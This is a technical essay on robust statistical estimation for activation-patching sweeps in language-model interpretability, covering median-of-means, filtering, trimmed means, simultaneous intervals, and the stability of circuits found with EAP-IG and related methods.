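A patching sweep measures the effects of many components or edges on the same prompts, so each prompt pair gives a vector with one entry per component or edge. For GPT-2 small, the vector has 144 entries for heads or 32,491 for edges. Each head has three inputs (query, key and value), each MLP has one, and the final logits have one. Every earlier component has an edge to each of these inputs. Counting the token embeddings as a component gives 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the logits.

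Estimating so many averages from one sample makes it more likely that some will be far off. An error with a 1% chance of affecting any one edge will affect about 325 of the 32,491, and ranking the edges by estimated effect tends to put overestimated ones at the top.

### The best achievable Euclidean error

Statisticians often measure the error of an estimated vector by its Euclidean distance from the true average vector, which is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in the entries. Lugosi and Mendelson take normally distributed data as the benchmark. With *n* prompts, the sample mean $\bar S$ then satisfies

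$$\lVert\bar S-\mu\rVert \le \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda_{\max}\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the effects. Its trace, Tr(Σ), is the sum of the variances of all the entries, and its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, is the largest variance along any single direction.

Suppose 144 heads vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1 logit. The trace is 144 and $\lambda_{\max}$ is 1, so with 1,000 prompts and 95% confidence the bound is 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 logits. If the heads always rose and fell together, $\lambda_{\max}$ would be 144 and the second term would grow to 0.93. The confidence level affects only this second term, so when the heads vary independently, raising it close to 100% increases the bound very little.

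With heavy tails, the sample mean loses this guarantee. The natural replacement is to average the vectors in each block of prompts and take a median of the block averages, but a median of vectors has no standard definition. One option is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the block averages, which is easy to compute. Another is the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of them. Lugosi and Mendelson prove that the error of the second is at most

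$$4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)\,(8\ln(1/\delta)+1)}{n}},$$

and they report a similar bound for the geometric median. Neither bound matches the benchmark, because the confidence level multiplies the whole trace. At 95% confidence the bound is about 20 times $\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)/n}$, while Chebyshev's inequality gives the ordinary mean a factor of 4.5. The block method has the better guarantee only when δ is below about 0.001.

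Median-of-means tournaments match the form of the benchmark for any distribution with a finite covariance matrix. One candidate vector defeats another if it is closer to the averages of more than half the blocks. With high probability, the true average defeats every vector that is far from it, so the estimator picks a vector that only nearby vectors can match or beat. But the theorem's constants, which Lugosi and Mendelson chose to keep the proof simple, are 960 for the first term and 240 for the second. For the 144 independent heads, the guaranteed bound on the error would be 364 logits. The theorem also requires 738 blocks at 95% confidence, which leaves fewer than two prompts per block in a sample of 1,000.

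### Heavy tails and contamination

A second line of work uses a contamination model, in which most observations come from the distribution of interest but a fraction ε do not. The heavy-tail model, by contrast, treats every observation as genuine, so the extreme ones belong in the average. Huber's version of contamination adds bad points without regard to the good ones. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) uses a harsher version, in which an adversary inspects the sample and replaces some of its points with anything.

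Their method, filtering, works because a group of points can't shift the average far without also increasing the variance in the direction of the shift. Suppose 5% of prompts have effects that are 0.6 logits higher in each of the 144 independent heads. This is hard to notice in any one head because it is only 0.6 standard deviations. But across all the heads, the shifts combine to a distance of 0.6 × √144 = 7.2, and the variance along that direction rises from 1 to about 3.5. The algorithm finds the direction of largest variance, projects every prompt onto it, removes the prompts that lie further out than the model of the good data allows, and repeats until no direction has too much variance.

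If the good data have variance at most σ² in every direction, filtering achieves a Euclidean error of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\sigma$, regardless of the number of components. For *d* components, it needs $(d/\varepsilon)\ln d$ prompts, up to a constant factor. With ε at 5%, that is about 14,000 prompts for GPT-2 small's heads and almost 7 million for its edges.

Under contamination, more prompts do not reduce the error below this level. The head with the rare effect changes the logit difference by 5 on 1% of prompts. An adversary who controls 1% of the sample could replace all of those effects with zeros, and the data would look exactly like those from a head that does nothing. No estimator could tell the two heads apart, although their average effects differ by 0.05, which is also the value of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\sigma$ here, since σ is about 0.5. A method that protects against 1% contamination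 may therefore miss this head's entire average effect. In the heavy-tail model, estimating the same effect only requires a large enough sample.

*On the robustness to adversarial corruption and to heavy-tailed data* (Depersin and Lecué, 2021) combines the two models. The data start as independent vectors with a finite covariance matrix, and an adversary then changes a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them. This contamination adds a term of order $\varepsilon^{\alpha}$ to the error. The exponent α depends on the tails of the original data. It is 1 for normal data and can be as low as 1/2 when only the variance is finite. The estimator is mainly of theoretical interest, because the exact algorithm the paper cites is impractical above five dimensions.

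For patching, the contamination model suits faulty prompts and numerical errors, and the heavy-tail model suits genuine effects. Filtering doesn't show which of these is being removed. The 5% of prompts in the example could come from a broken template or from one that uses another mechanism. Filtering may be more useful for finding such groups than for estimation, because it can detect a small shift shared by many components that wouldn't be visible in any single column.

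Filtering has one advantage over taking a separate median for each component. It keeps or drops whole prompts, so every component is averaged over the same prompts. Contributions that add up on every prompt therefore still add up after averaging.

### The worst entry

Choosing a circuit reliably requires a limit on the largest error in any entry, because a small Euclidean error is not enough. A Euclidean error of 0.38 logits could mean that each of 144 heads is off by about 0.03, or that 143 are exact and one is off by 0.38, which could easily move it across the cut-off. If every estimate is instead within *r* of its true value, every component whose true effect is more than *r* from a fixed cut-off ends up on the correct side, and any two components whose true effects differ by more than 2*r* are in the right order. This requirement is strict, and a researcher who can accept a few wrong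 edges could use a weaker one.

The Euclidean benchmark is a poor guide to the largest error when there are many components. With 1,000 prompts and 32,491 independent edges, each with a standard deviation of 1 logit, even the ideal bound is 5.8 logits, and all of that error could fall on one edge.

The union bound controls the largest error directly. The probability that at least one of *d* estimates fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities, so if each fails with probability at most δ/*d*, all of them hold with probability at least 1 − δ. This is true however the components are correlated. Replacing δ by δ/*d* in the single-component guarantees gives

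$$\text{sample mean: } \sigma\sqrt{\frac{d}{n\delta}}, \qquad \text{median of means: } \sigma\sqrt{\frac{32\ln(d/\delta)}{n}},$$

where σ is the largest standard deviation of any component. The table shows both for 1,000 independent prompts and δ = 0.05, with the bound for normally distributed effects for comparison.

| Components | Sample mean, finite variance | Median of means, finite variance | Sample mean, normal effects |
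|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14σ | 0.31σ | 0.06σ |
| 144 heads | 1.70σ | 0.50σ | 0.11σ |
| 32,491 edges | 25.5σ | 0.65σ | 0.15σ |

The first bound grows with the square root of the number of components, while the second grows only with the square root of that number's logarithm. The median of means has the better guarantee only when there are nine or more components. In GPT-2 small, an edge's standard deviation is often half its mean effect. For such an edge, 0.65σ is about a third of the effect and 25.5σ is almost 13 times the effect.

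These guarantees cover the worst case, which is unrealistic for the sample mean. For its error to come close to 25.5σ, each edge would need an effect of about 25,500σ on roughly one prompt in 650 million, with different prompts for different edges. If σ is 1 logit, no patching effect could be nearly that large. Under the earlier illustrative cap, no effect is more than 166 logits from its average. Bernstein's inequality, which uses both the variance and the range, then reduces the sample mean's bound for all 32,491 edges from 25.5 logits to about 1.6. The median of means still has the better guarantee, but by a factor of between two and three instead of 39.

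When the tails are moderate, the sample mean typically has a smaller error than the median of means. Lugosi and Mendelson cite a result that, if the third moment is finite and the number of blocks grows slowly enough, the median of means is approximately normal in large samples, with π/2 times the variance of the sample mean. Its standard error is therefore about 25% larger.

Simultaneous guarantees also make the median of means worse at detecting rare effects, because it needs 108 blocks to cover all the edges, compared with 24 for one component. That leaves about nine prompts per block, so the estimate is usually zero for an edge that affects fewer than 7% of prompts. If each block has to contain whole templates because prompts are dependent, the 15 IOI templates allow at most 15 blocks, which is too few even for one component.

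### Simultaneous intervals

The union bound makes intervals wider than necessary when components are strongly correlated, because their estimates tend to fail together. *Gaussian approximations and multiplier bootstrap for maxima of sums* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato, 2012) approximates the distribution of the largest error directly, even with far more components than observations. Applied to patching, the bootstrap version would resample whole prompts, which keeps the correlations between components. For each resample, the researcher computes how far every component's mean has moved, in units of its standard deviation, and records the largest movement. The 95th percentile of these maxima sets the width of all the intervals.

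With ordinary means, this works only if the tails are light enough for the number of components. In *A remark on moment-dependent phase transitions in high-dimensional Gaussian approximations*, Kock and Preinerstorfer (2023) locate the boundary at about $d=n^{p/2-1}$, where *d* is the number of components, *n* is the number of prompts and *p* is the number of finite moments. For 1,000 prompts, this gives 32 components if *p* is 3, 1,000 if *p* is 4 and about 31,600 if *p* is 5. GPT-2 small's edges would therefore need slightly more than five finite moments. The boundary doesn't determine what happens at 1,000 prompts, because it describes behavior as *n* grows and because patching effects in logits are bounded, so all their moments are finite. But it suggests that tails light enough for a reliable interval around a single average could still make the intervals for a whole sweep unreliable.

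Trimmed means tolerate heavier tails. In *Robust high-dimensional Gaussian and bootstrap approximations for trimmed sample means*, Resende (2024) proves that the approximation holds for them when the data have a finite moment of some order above two, even if the number of components grows exponentially with a small power of the sample size. It also holds when some of the data are contaminated, provided the contaminated share shrinks as the sample grows. *Sharp High-Dimensional Self-Normalized Central Limit Theorems* (2026) lists similar growth conditions for winsorised and clipped means. All these conditions are rates with unspecified constants, so simulations are a better guide for samples of 1,000.

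Resende's simulations used 200 or 1,000 observations of 1,000 or 5,000 components. In the contaminated setting, Resende set every entry to 10 in a handful of vectors (five out of 1,000 in the largest case), and intervals from ordinary means and from a method based on median of means performed badly. Trimmed means gave the narrowest intervals across the settings while keeping high coverage. Winsorised means performed comparably but gave wider intervals. But the heavy-tailed data were symmetric, so trimming both ends could not bias the estimates the way it would with skewed patching effects.

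Trimming could also hide the head with the rare effect. Resende's simulations trim about ln *d* values at each end, which would be 11 values for *d* = 32,491 edges. In about 70% of samples of 1,000 prompts, trimming that many would remove every affected prompt and leave a zero-width interval at zero. Resende's theorem does not cover this case because one of its conditions limits how much of a component's variance can come from values rare enough to be trimmed.

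Other recent work extends the median of means to infinite collections of averages, where a union bound is useless. Høgsgaard and Paudice (2025), in *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means*, replace the infinite collection with a finite one that gives nearly the same averages on most blocks, then apply a union bound to the finite collection. Their theorem covers distributions with infinite variance but requires at least 7,002 blocks. With a finite variance and a target error of σ, each block requires 102,400 observations, or about 700 million in total. *Uniform mean estimation via generic chaining* (2025) constructs a different estimator whose error matches the normal benchmark even for heavy-tailed collections. A patching sweep needs neither result because its list of edges is finite, and the simple union bound gives far better constants.

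### Robust means of activations

The closest experiments on language models estimate average activations. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, tested about a dozen estimators on data with nearly as many dimensions as observations, or more. In one test they drew 500-dimensional normal data and replaced 10% of the points with corrupted ones. The table shows the average Euclidean error over five runs.

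| Estimator | 500 observations | 200 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 2.47 | 2.74 |
| Standard filter | 13.49 | 17.06 |
| Adjusted filter | 1.07 | 1.69 |
| Quantum entropy filter | 20.81 | 20.88 |
| Adjusted quantum entropy filter | 1.04 | 1.70 |

The quantum entropy filter scores each point using many directions at once instead of only the one with the largest variance. Both standard filters did far worse than the sample mean because they are designed for clean data with a variance close to 1 in every direction, which requires far more observations than dimensions. With 500 of each, the largest variance in clean data is about $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2=4$, so the filters kept deleting good points until few were left. Anderson and Phillips added the missing $\sqrt{d/n}$ to the threshold, which brought the errors close to those of a clean sample's mean, about 1.0 and 1.6. For 32,491 edges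 and 1,000 prompts, the same formula gives a largest variance of about 45 for clean data, so only a very large shift would stand out.

On clean normal data, no estimator noticeably beat the sample mean. When the uncorrupted data came from a *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom and the sample also contained corrupted points, several robust estimators did better than the mean of the uncorrupted points alone. This is the study's most relevant result for heavy tails, but the *t* distribution, like the normal, is symmetric.

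Anderson and Phillips also used activations for the word "field" from four language models. The good data came from sentences about fields of land and the corrupted data from sentences about fields of study. The adjusted quantum entropy filter almost recovered the average for land, once they stopped it from deleting too many points. The median of means also beat the sample mean, while the adjusted standard filter failed badly. The sentences about fields of study count as corruption only because the researchers chose the other meaning as their target. Similarly, whether a second group of prompts in a patching study counts as corruption depends on which population the researcher wants the average to describe.

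In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) studied steering vectors, directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A common way to make one is to average the activations on responses that show a behaviour, such as seeking power, and subtract the average on responses that do not. The researchers tested six behaviours in three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, using 800 pairs of responses to build each vector and 200 to test it. The score was the average logit difference between the answer that shows the behaviour and the one that does not.

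Steering mostly still worked when 10–20% of the pairs were corrupted. Random text had little effect. Swapping the two responses in a pair did more damage, mainly by shortening the vector. If a fraction η of pairs are swapped at random, the expected difference of means is multiplied by 1 − 2η and keeps its direction, so swapping 20% of the pairs leaves 60% of its length. Pairs from another behaviour were worse because they changed the vector's direction and could introduce that behaviour.

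Only one robust method, by Lee and Valiant, helped consistently. It makes a rough estimate of the centre and gives less weight to points far from it. It matched the clean result with up to 30% random text and came close with swapped pairs, except at 40%. When the injected behaviour resembled the intended one, the method was less reliable and sometimes moved the vector further towards the injected behaviour. Most of the other robust estimators, including the median of means, gave almost the same result as the corrupted mean, and the quantum entropy filter often found no outliers at all. Using 8,068 training pairs instead of 800 reduced the variance but did not meaningfully change the results, as expected if the error comes from contamination rather than a small sample.

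These results are of little help in choosing an estimator for patching effects. A steering vector works through its overall direction and length, so Euclidean error is a sensible measure, but a circuit depends on individual entries. The steering experiments also have a known right answer, the mean of the uncorrupted pairs. When the extreme effects in a patching sweep are genuine, there is no corrupted part to remove. An estimator that gives distant points less weight could therefore do well on steering but miss the effects of specialist heads.

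### Why the top-ranked effect is too large

Ranking introduces a bias even if every estimate is unbiased. A component is more likely to come first if its error makes its effect look larger, so the estimated effect of the top component is too large on average. Suppose 1,000 prompts give each component a standard error of 0.032 logits, and no component has any true effect. With independent, normally distributed errors, the largest of 144 estimated effects would average about 0.09 logits in size, and the largest of 32,491 about 0.14.

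The bias is small when one component has a much larger effect than the rest, because that component would rank first with almost any estimation error. The bias is larger when several components have similar effects. If ten heads all have a true effect of −0.50 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, the top-ranked estimate will average about −0.58.

Heavy tails can make the bias much worse. Suppose each of 1,000 edges changes the logit difference by 5 on a random 0.1% of prompts, drawn independently for each edge, and has no effect on the rest. Each edge's true average effect is then 0.005. In a sample of 1,000 prompts, a typical edge affects about one prompt, but the edge that affects the most usually affects five or six. Its estimated effect is therefore 0.025 or 0.03, five or six times the true value, and on new prompts its estimate would be typical of the other edges. A robust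 estimator reduces the influence of a few prompts on which edge ranks first, but selecting the largest estimate still introduces some bias whenever the estimates have random error.

Simultaneous intervals protect against this because, if they hold for every component, they also hold for whichever one ranks first. An easier solution is to choose components on one set of prompts and remeasure their effects on another, as Huang did with the top five heads on the copying task. The second set doesn't influence the choice, so each chosen component's average on that set is an unbiased estimate of its effect.

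Re-measuring also changes which estimator has the better guarantee. Suppose a researcher uses 500 of the 1,000 prompts to choose five edges and the other 500 to measure them again. The union bound now has to cover only those five edges. At 95% confidence, the sample mean is guaranteed to be within 0.45σ of the true mean for all five, and the median of means within 0.54σ, so the sample mean is again the better choice, even if we assume only a finite variance. But the second half can't recover an important edge that the first half missed. It should also use new templates, because repeating the old ones can't correct for an edge that ranked highly only because of them.

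## Whether other statistics change reported circuits

Heavy tails matter in practice only if they change what papers report. A circuit paper usually reports a list of edges, a ranking of the most important components, and a faithfulness score. Any of these can change while the others stay the same.

### How the edge list changes with the prompts

Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to measure how much circuits depend on the sample. They resampled a fixed dataset with replacement 100 times and ran the whole EAP-IG pipeline on each resample, from scoring the edges to selecting the circuit. The Jaccard index between pairs of the resulting circuits averaged 0.561 over eight combinations of model and task.

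Two circuits with the same number of edges and a Jaccard index of *J* share a fraction 2*J*/(1 + *J*) of their edges, so an index of 0.561 means they share about 72%. This is far more than expected by chance, since two random circuits of 20 edges from the 32,491 in GPT-2 small would almost never have an edge in common. But two researchers with equally good samples could still disagree about more than a quarter of each circuit's edges.

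The index ranged from 0.33 for Greater-Than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to 1.00 for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the circuit is a single edge. It changes in large steps when circuits are small. Two seven-edge circuits have an index of 0.75 if they differ in one edge and 0.56 if they differ in two. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and only the one-edge circuit reaches it.

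Newly generated datasets gave more similar circuits, with an average index of 0.790. This is odd, because two bootstrap resamples should differ about as much as two new samples of the same size: the difference between their means has a variance of about $2\sigma^2/n$ in both cases. The bootstrap and the new datasets probably differed in some other way. Méloux and colleagues also report the circuit error, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, it averaged 0.66 with the bootstrap and 0.15 with new datasets. The figure of 0.561 may therefore reflect the particular datasets as much as sampling error.

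In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the token embeddings instead of using corrupted prompts. Strong noise made the circuits more stable, but they reproduced the model's behaviour poorly.

### Replacing the sum with the median

The same study includes the most direct comparison of statistics, between circuits built from summed EAP-IG scores and circuits built from median scores. It reports how much each circuit overlaps with a reference circuit, which always matches one of the configurations compared. The paper calls this reference the "median circuit", a name unrelated to median scores.

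In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the sum circuit's overlap with the reference was 0.571 on Greater-Than, 0.182 on IOI and 1.000 on subject–verb agreement. The median circuit's overlap was 0.086, 1.000 and 0.840 on the same tasks. These figures look erratic because they compare each circuit with a third one, but combined with the circuit sizes, they determine or limit how many edges the sum and median circuits share. On IOI, the median circuit is the reference and has 6 edges, while the sum circuit has 7. If they share *k* edges, their overlap is *k*/(13 − *k*), and a value of 0.182 means they share 2. On Greater-Than, the 28-edge reference contains all 16 edges of the sum circuit but only 3 of the median circuit's 10, so the sum and median circuits share at most 3.

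The table gives the results of this calculation for all three models. The last column shows the average overlap between two bootstrap resamples, for comparison.

| Model and task | Edges, sum | Edges, median | Shared | Jaccard, sum and median | Jaccard, two resamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Greater-Than | 16 | 10 | at most 3 | at most 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 7 | 6 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
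| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, agreement | 25 | 21 | 21 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 7 | 11 | 5 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, agreement | 26 | 24 | 24 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| GPT-2 small, agreement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In GPT-2 small, the choice of statistic made no difference. On subject–verb agreement in both Llama models, the median circuit lies entirely within the sum circuit, and the two are more alike than circuits from two resamples. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the median changed the circuit about as much as resampling did. The median clearly changed the circuit more than resampling did only in the first two rows, Greater-Than and IOI. In that IOI row, the overlap between resamples varies so much (its standard deviation is 0.26) that 0.18 is unremarkable, so Greater-Than is the only case where the statistic may matter more than the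 sample. The comparison slightly understates the median's effect relative to resampling, because two resamples differ more from each other than either does from the original dataset.

It is also unclear whether the median is taken across the dimensions of an activation or across prompts. EAP-IG combines numbers across dimensions first and then across prompts, and only a median across prompts would limit the influence of extreme prompts. Méloux and colleagues call the setting an "aggregation function" without specifying which step it changes. The label "sum" fits the first step, because a dot product is a sum over dimensions. But the results fit a median across prompts better, because a median across dimensions would discard most of what the dot product adds up, and it would be surprising if it still selected the same 20 edges out of 32,491.

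The sum and median circuits had nearly the same error, but this is weak evidence that they are equally good. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, both had an error of 0.69, meaning that their output differed from the full model's on 69% of prompts. Circuits of 3 and 12 edges also had an error of 0.69. If the error is the same whichever edges a circuit contains, it can't be used to tell whether one circuit is better than another.

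### Counting prompts instead of averaging effects

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) score every attention head and MLP on each of 1,000 prompts and keep the components that rank in the top 10% on at least half the prompts. They don't use the mean across prompts, and each prompt counts once, however large its effects are. The rule would exclude the specialist head from earlier, which matters on only one prompt in twenty, but could include a head with the same mean and a steady effect.

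Across models and tasks, a median of 88.6% of each prompt's top components also belonged to the task's circuit. Most prompts therefore share the same leading components, whose high scores can be explained without a few extreme prompts. But much of this overlap comes from MLPs that score highly on any task. MLPs made up over 90% of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma 2 models, and EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56.

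Only 3.9% of each prompt's top neurons belonged to the task's circuit. The choice of statistic probably matters far more for individual neurons, because the mean can include neurons that are important on only a few prompts, while the majority rule excludes them. Li and Subramani do not build circuits from the mean for comparison, so the size of the difference is unknown.

Neither study recomputes a published circuit with a trimmed mean or median of means. A direct test would start from exact patching effects and keep the prompts, the circuit size and the selection rule fixed. The researcher would then check whether changing the statistic alters the circuit more than drawing a new sample does.

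### Near-ties at the cut-off

An edge list can be unstable even if every effect is normally distributed. Suppose two edges have true average effects of 0.100 and 0.098 logits, and their effects vary independently across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 500 prompts, the difference between the two sample means has a standard error of 0.0032. The weaker edge ranks first in 26% of samples. Two samples disagree about the order 39% of the time, which changes the circuit if the cut-off falls between these edges.

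How much of a circuit changes this way depends on how many edges lie near the cut-off. An edge enters one circuit but not the other when the cut-off falls between its two estimates. Suppose the *k*-th largest effect is proportional to 1/*k*, and every edge has a coefficient of variation *c* and roughly normal estimation errors. The share of edges in one circuit that are missing from the other is then about

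$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{\pi n}}.$$

With 500 prompts and *c* = 0.5, a common value for exact patching in GPT-2 small, the share is 1.3% and the Jaccard index is 0.975. For the index to fall to 0.561, *c* would have to be about 11, or between 5 and 6 if the effects fell off more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. Ordinary variation across a few hundred prompts therefore explains only a small part of the observed instability, unless many edges are almost exactly tied.

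The selection procedure can amplify the effect of a near-tie between edges. Nikankin and colleagues describe the usual greedy algorithm, which works backwards from the output, repeatedly adding the highest-ranked edges that lead into components already in the circuit, and then prunes anything unconnected. If an edge close to the output narrowly misses selection, every edge connected only through it is lost too.

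This may be why circuit sizes vary so much. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the scoring variants that Méloux and colleagues tested gave circuits with 5 to 448 edges. The largest contains all 7 edges of the reference circuit, but its Jaccard index with the reference is only 0.016. A low index can therefore result from one circuit being much larger, even if the two agree on the most important edges.

### Errors in the approximate scores

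Wu and colleagues reduced the instability by changing only how they score edges. If an activation takes the values $a_0, \dots, a_K$ over the *K* steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, with gradient $g_k$ at step *k*, its EAP-IG score is

$$\text{EAP-IG: }\ (a_K-a_0)\,\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k.$$

This gives every gradient the same weight, even if the activation hardly moves during some steps. CEAP, the method of Wu and colleagues, weights each gradient by how far the activation moves in that step:

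$$\text{CEAP: }\ \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k).$$

For example, suppose two activations each go from 0 to 1 in two steps. The first moves by 0.9 while its gradient is 0, then by 0.1 while its gradient is 5. The second moves by 0.5 in each step, with a gradient of 1 throughout. EAP-IG gives scores of 2.5 and 1, while CEAP gives 0.5 and 1. If the gradients stay constant within each step and the two contributions add, the activations change the metric by 0.5 and 1, so EAP-IG ranks them in the wrong order.

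Wu and colleagues prove that when components' contributions add, CEAP's score always ranks the components correctly in the limit of many small steps. Summing a component's gradient times its movement along the whole path gives its total contribution to the change, which equals its exact patching effect when contributions add. EAP-IG does not have this property. The proof doesn't cover components that interact, as they do in a real network.

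The stability test compared the circuits from each pair of four 1,000-prompt samples, drawn from about 10,000 prompts. Each template was tested separately, since templates can activate different circuits, in four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Compared with EAP-IG, CEAP gave a similar or higher Jaccard index and about equally faithful circuits. Both methods average scores over the same prompts and select edges in the same way, so the improvement must come from the scores. This is good evidence that approximation error causes some of the instability, but it doesn't show how much would remain with exact patching.

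Li and Subramani found an even larger effect of the scoring method. They compared EAP-IG with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a signal that preserves the total attribution from one layer to the next. The two methods' component scores for the same prompt had an average rank correlation of 0.36. The circuits the two methods produced for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. No statistic computed across prompts could remove this difference, because the two methods' scores already differ on single prompts.

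Nikankin and colleagues replaced the greedy algorithm with integer linear programming, which finds the connected circuit with the highest total score for a given number of edges. In early experiments, the total scores rose significantly, but faithfulness did not. They suggest that the scores do not match the edges' true importance well enough for better optimisation to help.

### Redundant circuits

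Redundancy could also make the edge list unstable. If two routes through the model carry the same information, a small change in the sample may determine which one enters the circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. Méloux and colleagues report that the Jaccard indices in GPT-2 small appeared to cluster around several values, and they interpret this as a sign that the search converges on one of several distinct circuits.

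A heavy tail could produce similar clusters under the bootstrap. If one extreme prompt determines the scores of several edges, the circuit will depend on how many times a resample contains that prompt. But the clusters also appeared with newly generated datasets, which makes redundancy or near-ties more likely explanations than a single prompt. Méloux and colleagues caution that instability is consistent with several equally valid circuits but doesn't prove that they exist.

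### The ranking of leading components

Rankings of attention heads can be much more stable than edge lists. In Huang's ablation experiment, the head rankings from the two halves of the data had a rank correlation of 0.974. If we treat that as an ordinary correlation, the estimation error in each half is about a sixth of the spread between heads.

The conditions favoured a stable ranking. Huang measured exact effects instead of approximating them, and used no cut-off that could make a small difference decide whether a head was included. All the prompts also followed one pattern, so the result does not show that the ranking would hold for other templates. Huang used a single split and did not test how much the top five heads would change with another.

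An error in the code changed the ranking of heads far more than the sample did. GPT-2 mixes the outputs of its heads in a final projection before adding them to the residual stream. Huang found an existing implementation that zeroed part of the result after this projection, which removes a slice of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. The effects it measured had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists shared no heads. A robust mean would not have revealed the error, because the error affected every prompt.

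The top-ranked edges also seem to be more stable than the rest. Méloux and colleagues generated 330 circuits for one task in GPT-2 small, varying the data, scoring method, aggregation, intervention and pruning. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and about half of those appeared in fewer than 10% of the circuits. The most common edge, from the MLP in layer 10 to the logits, appeared in 91.5%. This pattern fits near-ties between edge scores better than heavy-tailed effects, because near-ties mostly affect edges close to the cut-off, while an extreme prompt can move an edge from anywhere in the ranking to the top.

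Rankings can also change because of redundancy and interactions. In the IOI experiments of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, head 9.9 ranked first or twelfth depending on the patching direction. Sampling error can't explain this, because both rankings came from the same prompt pairs.

### The faithfulness score

Faithfulness can stay almost constant while the edges change. Across bootstrap resamples for IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the average Jaccard index was 0.34, but the circuit error stayed near 0.69, with a coefficient of variation of 0.07. Conversely, Hanna and colleagues found that two circuits can overlap substantially without being equally faithful.

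Rai and colleagues provide more evidence that overlap poorly predicts behaviour. In their transfer tests between variants of a task, the median Jaccard index was lower when neither circuit transferred (0.45), but almost the same when both transferred (0.54) as when only one did (0.55).

Rai and colleagues bootstrapped each variant's 200 test prompts to estimate a noise floor, meaning how much a circuit's score might vary by chance. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the loss of faithfulness exceeded the larger of the two variants' noise floors. As a rough guide to scale, the 95% interval in the earlier IOI example was ±2.5 percentage points with 500 prompts and would be about ±3.9 points with 200.

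Some failures were much larger. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit for recalling the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 when the prompt asked for the eighth item. Sampling error in the test prompts could hardly explain such a drop, so a difference in mechanism is a better explanation. But the noise floor does not include the uncertainty from finding the circuit on one set of 600 prompts. To include it, a researcher would have to resample those prompts too and find a new circuit each time.

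The choice of replacement activations can also change the score. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues got a circuit error of 0.20 on Greater-Than with activations from corrupted prompts and 0.41 with mean activations computed separately for each token position. The two circuits contained different edges, so the replacement may have affected both which edges were chosen and their measured performance.

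### Selecting edges with the bootstrap

Nikankin and colleagues tried to improve faithfulness by removing edges with unstable scores. Not counting edges whose averages were extremely close to zero, 9.1% of edges had both positive and negative scores across 10 samples for IOI in GPT-2 small, as did 6.5% for a multiple-choice task in Qwen-2.5. Scores can change sign like this without a heavy tail. If errors are normally distributed, an edge whose true average is two standard errors from zero would show both signs in about a fifth of such sets of 10 samples.

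Their filter recomputes each edge's score on τ bootstrap resamples and forms the interval

$$\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{\tau}},$$

where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores across resamples. It keeps an edge if the whole interval lies beyond a fixed threshold. But $\sigma_e$ already estimates the standard error of the edge's average score, so dividing by $\sqrt{\tau}$ makes the interval too narrow. With their 10 resamples, the interval extends only 0.62 standard errors either way and would contain the true average about 45% of the time, not 95%. More resamples would make it narrower still without adding any prompts. The filter therefore works as a rule for selecting edges, but not as a 95% confidence test.

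On validation data, the filter improved one measure of faithfulness in all six combinations of model and task but worsened another in four of them. The first measure adds up a circuit's faithfulness across many sizes, so circuits that outperform the full model score higher. The second is the distance from the full model's behaviour, which rose from 0.025 to 0.285 for IOI in Qwen-2.5. Perhaps many weak edges matter together, even though each is hard to distinguish from zero.

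The filter's final score for each edge is still a mean, taken across resamples, so an edge with a few extreme effects can rank highly if it passes. The filter addresses uncertainty about an edge's score rather than the influence of individual prompts, which a robust estimator would address.

Hypothesis tests, such as the sign test in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, have a narrower scope because they evaluate a circuit that has already been chosen. They cannot show whether another sample of prompts would have produced the same circuit.
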